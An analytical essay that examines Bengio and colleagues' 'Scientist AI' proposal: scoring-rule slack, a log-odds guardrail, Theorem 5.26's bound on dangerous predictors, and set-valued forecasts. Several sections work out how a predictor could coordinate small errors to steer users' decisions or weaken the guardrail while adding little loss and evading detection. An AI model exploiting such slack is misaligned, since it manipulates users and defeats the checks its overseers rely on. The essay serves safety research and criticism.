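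Moving only those 200 reports, each just far enough to cross 0.50, would change the same decisions. The shifts would then range from 0 to 0.02, with an average square of 0.02²/3. Averaged over all 10,000 queries, the excess loss would be about 0.0000027, 150 times smaller than before.

In general, changing a fraction s of the decisions in this way adds s³/3 to the average loss. The number of decisions the predictor can change therefore falls only as the cube root of the tolerated excess loss. An average excess loss of 0.0004 would be enough to change about 1,060 decisions, and a thousandth of that loss would still be enough to change about 106.

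All of these are close calls, so slack gives a predictor little power to hurt any one user. As with the fruit growers, a user who acts at a true probability of 0.49 when the threshold is 0.50 loses only 0.01 of the stake by their own standards. Slack is more dangerous when someone cares which way users decide, such as a seller who gains 200 extra sales, or when a single close call matters enormously to other people.

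The targeted shift would be hard to detect from outcomes. The 200 altered reports differ from the true probabilities by 0.01 on average, while luck alone typically makes the observed frequency across 200 events differ from the average true probability by 0.035. The shift could be detected from the reports themselves, because none would fall between 0.48 and 0.50 and about 200 would be just above 0.50. Shifting every report by 0.02 leaves no such gap at the threshold, but lowers the expected score by 150 times as much.

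### Room to steer and a reason to steer

Errors within the slack can go in any direction. The three patterns of error in the next table all have the same average excess loss of 0.0004.

| Pattern of errors | Extra users who act | Users who wrongly hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random errors, standard deviation 0.02 | 80 | 80 |
| Every report 0.02 too high | 200 | 0 |
| Only reports near the threshold, moved just far enough | 1,060 | 0 |

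The random errors change 160 decisions but have almost no net effect. To steer users, a predictor needs errors that push their decisions in the same direction. A side incentive could produce such errors. If the predictor gained 0.0004 from each extra action, on the scale of the quadratic loss, its gain from changing all 200 decisions would exceed the added loss. Such errors could also arise by accident if many reports depend on the same faulty part of the network.

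Bengio and colleagues try to design the training process to remove the incentive, and they argue that dangerous accidents are rare.

### Training that never rewards consequences

The training objective must be zero at the Bayesian posterior and positive everywhere else. Like strict properness, this condition doesn't set a minimum on how fast the loss rises near the best answer, so the safety argument depends on what training leaves out.

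No part of training may depend on what happens because of the predictor's answers. Developers may not reward an answer for leading to a good outcome. They also may not choose between saved versions of the network by measuring errors after release, because that would favour a version whose forecasts made the world easier to predict. The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. If developers later observe what its answers caused, they may add those observations to the dataset for a new training run, as ordinary records.

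Formally, a relabelling is any swap of future events that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as exchanging heads and tails in every future coin toss. The rule is that training must treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike. An objective that rewarded the predictor for bringing about heads would break this rule, because swapping the labels would reverse the reward.

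The rule does not exclude all steering. Bengio and colleagues describe a position that drifts left or right partly in response to forecasts. Mirror symmetry rules out a predictor that always steers the position towards one spot on the right, but not one that steers it towards the centre, because the centre is its own mirror image. They also acknowledge that the rule is hard to check from a network's behaviour.

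*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea without the mathematics. Training starts from a random network, which is too incoherent to have lasting goals, and moves towards a posterior that has no goals. The difficulty is keeping the network from acquiring goals during training.

### A guardrail that compares log-odds

Before the system releases an answer, it runs a check called the guardrail. The designers specify a harmful event, H. The predictor estimates the probability of H if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. If releasing the answer raises the estimated log-odds of H by at least a set amount, the system withholds it.

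Suppose the risk is 0.001 without the answer and 0.002 with it. The log-odds rise by 0.69, nearly the same as for a rise from one in a million to two in a million. Comparing log-odds therefore makes the guardrail sensitive to small risks. It also cancels some errors, since a predictor that halves both estimates still reports nearly the same rise.

An error in only one estimate does not cancel out. If the predictor reports 0.001 in both cases, the rise disappears and the system releases the answer. That error adds only 0.000001 to the quadratic loss on the question, or 0.0004 nats to the logarithmic loss. The guardrail therefore relies on ratios between small probabilities, which the quadratic rule does least to keep accurate.

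Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, with the guardrail in place, its answers together raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with never answering. They calculate this increase using the posterior because nobody knows the true probabilities.

### Loss bands and Theorem 5.26

Training involves chance, in the network's starting values and in the order of the data. Theorem 5.26 limits the probability that it produces a dangerous predictor. The theorem sorts predictors into narrow bands by training loss and uses two quantities:

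- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band, among networks with random starting values and no training.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within any band.

At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The bound holds because, in each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad times the fraction before training, which is at most R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average of these fractions, so it cannot exceed the same limit.

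For example, if R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If C_bad were a billion, the limit would be 1, which would not rule out any probability.

The bands let the theorem hold however much training moves networks from high loss to low loss. C_bad restricts only training's tendency to favour dangerous networks over harmless ones with the same loss.

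| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is unaffected by relabelling equally likely futures | Proved |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given a finite C_bad |
| C_bad is small | Argued informally, unmeasured |
| R_shell is small | Argued informally, unmeasured |
| Real training follows the relabelling rule | A design requirement, hard to test |
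| The exact posterior's own answers, with the guardrail, stay within A_safe | Assumed |

The last assumption matters because small increases in risk can accumulate. A thousand answers that each raised the log-odds of H by 0.01 could together raise them by 10, turning a risk of one in a million into about 2 per cent. The designers also have to choose H and A_safe, and the theorem provides no way to check whether they chose well.

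Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can directly compute C_bad or R_shell in practice. They suggest searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it. Low-loss bands are especially hard to study because R_shell refers to untrained networks that happen to have that loss, and random starting values would almost never produce one.

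In their replies to objections, Bengio and colleagues also say that dangerous predictors have a high loss. The proof doesn't use this premise, and the threshold calculation is a reason to doubt it, since changing 200 decisions added only 0.0000027 to the average loss.

### How rare coordinated errors are

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors in a consistent pattern. In one example, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Harming 100 users might require it to misjudge 100 crucial replies to each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1 per cent of predictors in a band made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

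Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration and say that the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure itself depends entirely on independence. If one underlying mistake caused all 10,000 errors, the fraction would be 1 per cent.

Even a weak correlation between errors makes it much more likely that they will lean in one direction on average. If the same 10,000 reports have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the chance that the errors average at least 0.001 upward is about 1 in 3.5 million. If every pair of errors instead has a correlation of 0.01, the chance is about 31 per cent. A lean of 0.001 would change only about ten decisions on balance.

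The appendix to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives a more detailed limit for each loss band:

dangerous fraction after training ≤ e^(K + K₀ + ln N − dΨ).

Here d is roughly the number of questions the predictor can answer, N is the number of harmful patterns, and Ψ measures how quickly those patterns become rarer as d grows. K₀ accounts for starting values that favour harmful patterns, and K accounts for training that favours them by accident. Since d is enormous, the fraction is tiny if Ψ is not too close to zero and the other terms stay small. Bengio and colleagues assume that Ψ is positive, and they expect the other terms to depend on the number of coordinated errors that the harm requires, which is much smaller than d.

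The paper derives a value for Ψ only in an idealised case, where a predictor's deviations point in a uniformly random direction. Suppose there are 10,000 questions and the harm depends on errors in 100 of them. Those 100 questions account for 1 per cent of the total squared deviation on average, and the chance that they account for 5 per cent or more is below 10⁻⁸⁹.

This calculation would miss the targeted shift. The 200 reports near the threshold are 2 per cent of the total, and with an average excess loss of 0.0004, steering them accounts for only 0.7 per cent of the squared deviation, which is an unremarkable share. The direction of the errors would stand out, however, because all 200 point upwards, which has a probability below 10⁻⁶⁰ if they are independent.

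Errors in a trained network are rarely independent, because its answers share parameters. The log-odds comparison removes the simplest shared error, a constant added to every log-odds value, because the constant cancels exactly. But a network that underestimated how much people heed its answers would understate the effect of releasing those answers across many questions. This single mistake could weaken the guardrail everywhere, even with no goal behind it.

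Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that harmful deviations may follow directions in which the loss is flat and many networks lie, and that such deviations could then stop being rare. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and they propose checking whether features visible to training, such as gradients, predict which networks are dangerous.

### Harms that need only a few errors

The rarity argument applies to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, but one small error can also be dangerous. For example, a town might evacuate only if the forecast chance of a flood is above 0.50. If the true probability is 0.51 and the predictor reports 0.49, the town would not evacuate and people could die. Among predictors with random errors of that size, about half would err in the dangerous direction, so such errors are not rare. The guardrail is based on the assumption that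 withholding an answer is the cautious choice, but withholding this forecast could also be harmful.

Bengio and colleagues exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes, deliberate misuse, and groups of interacting predictors from the theorem's scope. They also leave open whether the posterior itself would reflect the relevant dangers. Their argument concerns a misaligned predictor, so even if it is entirely correct, users could still face ordinary errors near important thresholds.

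### Objections and replies

A network might develop an inner optimiser, a learned process that pursues a goal even though training never rewards one. Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors makes no difference to the theorem, since an inner optimiser would still have to bias many harm estimates consistently. They also want the system to explain its answers through statements whose probabilities the predictor evaluates, which would make a hidden plan easier to find. But they concede that a network could hold beliefs that it cannot express in such statements. The reply about rarity is weakest against an inner optimiser, because a single internal goal could coordinate thousands of errors.

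*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* considers a related worry, that a theory with a hidden agenda might explain the data as well as an honest one. The paper's prior favours shorter theories, so ten extra bits to describe the agenda would divide the theory's prior probability by 1,024. That penalty is strong in the exact posterior, but a network that only approximates the posterior could still give the longer theory too much weight. This error would barely change the average loss if the two theories disagreed on only a few questions.

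Another objection is that a predictor can understate small risks while adding little to its average loss, as in the dam example. Bengio and colleagues require training to give a minimum share of its weight to questions about harm. Suppose that share is 10 per cent and the overall average excess loss is 0.0001 nats. The average excess loss on the harm questions is then at most 0.001 nats. Reporting a risk of 0.002 as 0.001 adds only 0.0004 nats, so the predictor could still make this mistake on every harm question. To limit the mistake to 1 per cent of harm questions, training would have to reduce the overall average excess loss to about 0.0000004 nats. The minimum share therefore helps only if training uses a logarithmic loss and is very thorough.

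Finite computation raises the same difficulty more generally. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer to its unique best answer. They add that approximation errors do not create a reward for steering the world, which seems right. They also expect such errors to appear as higher loss or greater uncertainty, which is less convincing because small coordinated errors add so little to the loss.

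For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, the paper gives a simpler result that needs no argument about rarity. With unlimited computation, the predictor converges to the posterior, and its guarded answers become as safe as the posterior's, but no real system reaches that limit.

### Margins and abstention

Users could add a safety margin to the threshold at which they act. If no report is off by more than 0.02, users who act only on reports above 0.52 could not be pushed into acting when the posterior is below 0.50. But with an honest predictor, they would also decline the 200 cases between 0.50 and 0.52.

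The margin has to cover the error on each question, and a low average loss does not guarantee that it will. It must also be small compared with the threshold, so a margin of 0.02 is no use to someone who wants to reject any action with a risk above 0.001. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests estimating the uncertainty of each prediction and lowering the acceptable risk when that uncertainty is high, but the margin is then only as reliable as the uncertainty estimate.

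If the system abstained on reports between 0.48 and 0.52, an honest predictor would leave 400 of the 10,000 users to decide for themselves. A predictor that added 0.02 to every report could no longer give anyone an answer on the wrong side of 0.50. But it could still make the system withhold 200 correct refusals, those with honest reports between 0.46 and 0.48. How much this matters depends on what those users do without an answer.

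### Reporting an interval

From an interval such as 0.48 to 0.52, a user with a threshold of 0.50 can see that the forecast does not settle the decision. Intervals are harder to train for directly, because proper scoring rules do not easily reward honest sets of probabilities. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, avoids this problem by training a network to give ordinary single probabilities and then using a fixed search procedure to build the set.

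The proposal deals with forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors also read the answer. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each become accurate if announced, so a system that chose among them would also be choosing the startup's chance of success. Bengio and colleagues have the surrounding program make such choices under written and audited criteria, and Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the answer that commits to the least about the future.

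Heitzig removes the choice by having the system report the smallest set that remains correct even if the reader narrows it down and acts on only part of it. Suppose the startup's chance is 0.4 if the founder gets no answer, and she reacts no more strongly to an interval than to the values inside it. The system then reports the interval from 0.1 to 0.4, because repeated announcements starting from 0.4 would settle on 0.1. A version that treats all the self-fulfilling answers alike would report 0.1 to 0.9.

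This rule removes a freedom that would exist even with perfect training, but it leaves slack in place. Heitzig proves that the set shrinks to a single probability when a forecast has no effect on its outcome. The network can still err around that probability.

When the forecast does affect the outcome, the rule can magnify errors. If the network overestimated every reaction in the founder's example by 0.02, the lower end of the interval would move from 0.10 to about 0.14. An error in the startup's chance without an answer can have a much larger effect. If that chance is 0.79, the interval runs from 0.10 to 0.79, but if the network puts it at 0.81, the interval runs from 0.81 to 0.90. An error of 0.02, with a quadratic excess loss of 0.0004, would turn a mostly discouraging answer into a very encouraging one.

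Heitzig also suggests intervals for the guardrail. The system would release the answer, withhold it or refer the case to someone else based on the highest risk in the interval. This works like a safety margin that widens on uncertain questions, so it too depends on how accurately the system sets the interval's ends.

Training such a system raises a further problem, which Heitzig leaves open. The network must predict how people would react to many possible reports, but people react only to the one the system releases. The search also uses the predictions about the other reports to build the interval, and no outcome can directly correct them. Fornasiere and colleagues likewise say that accurately evaluating such hypothetical answers is an open problem.
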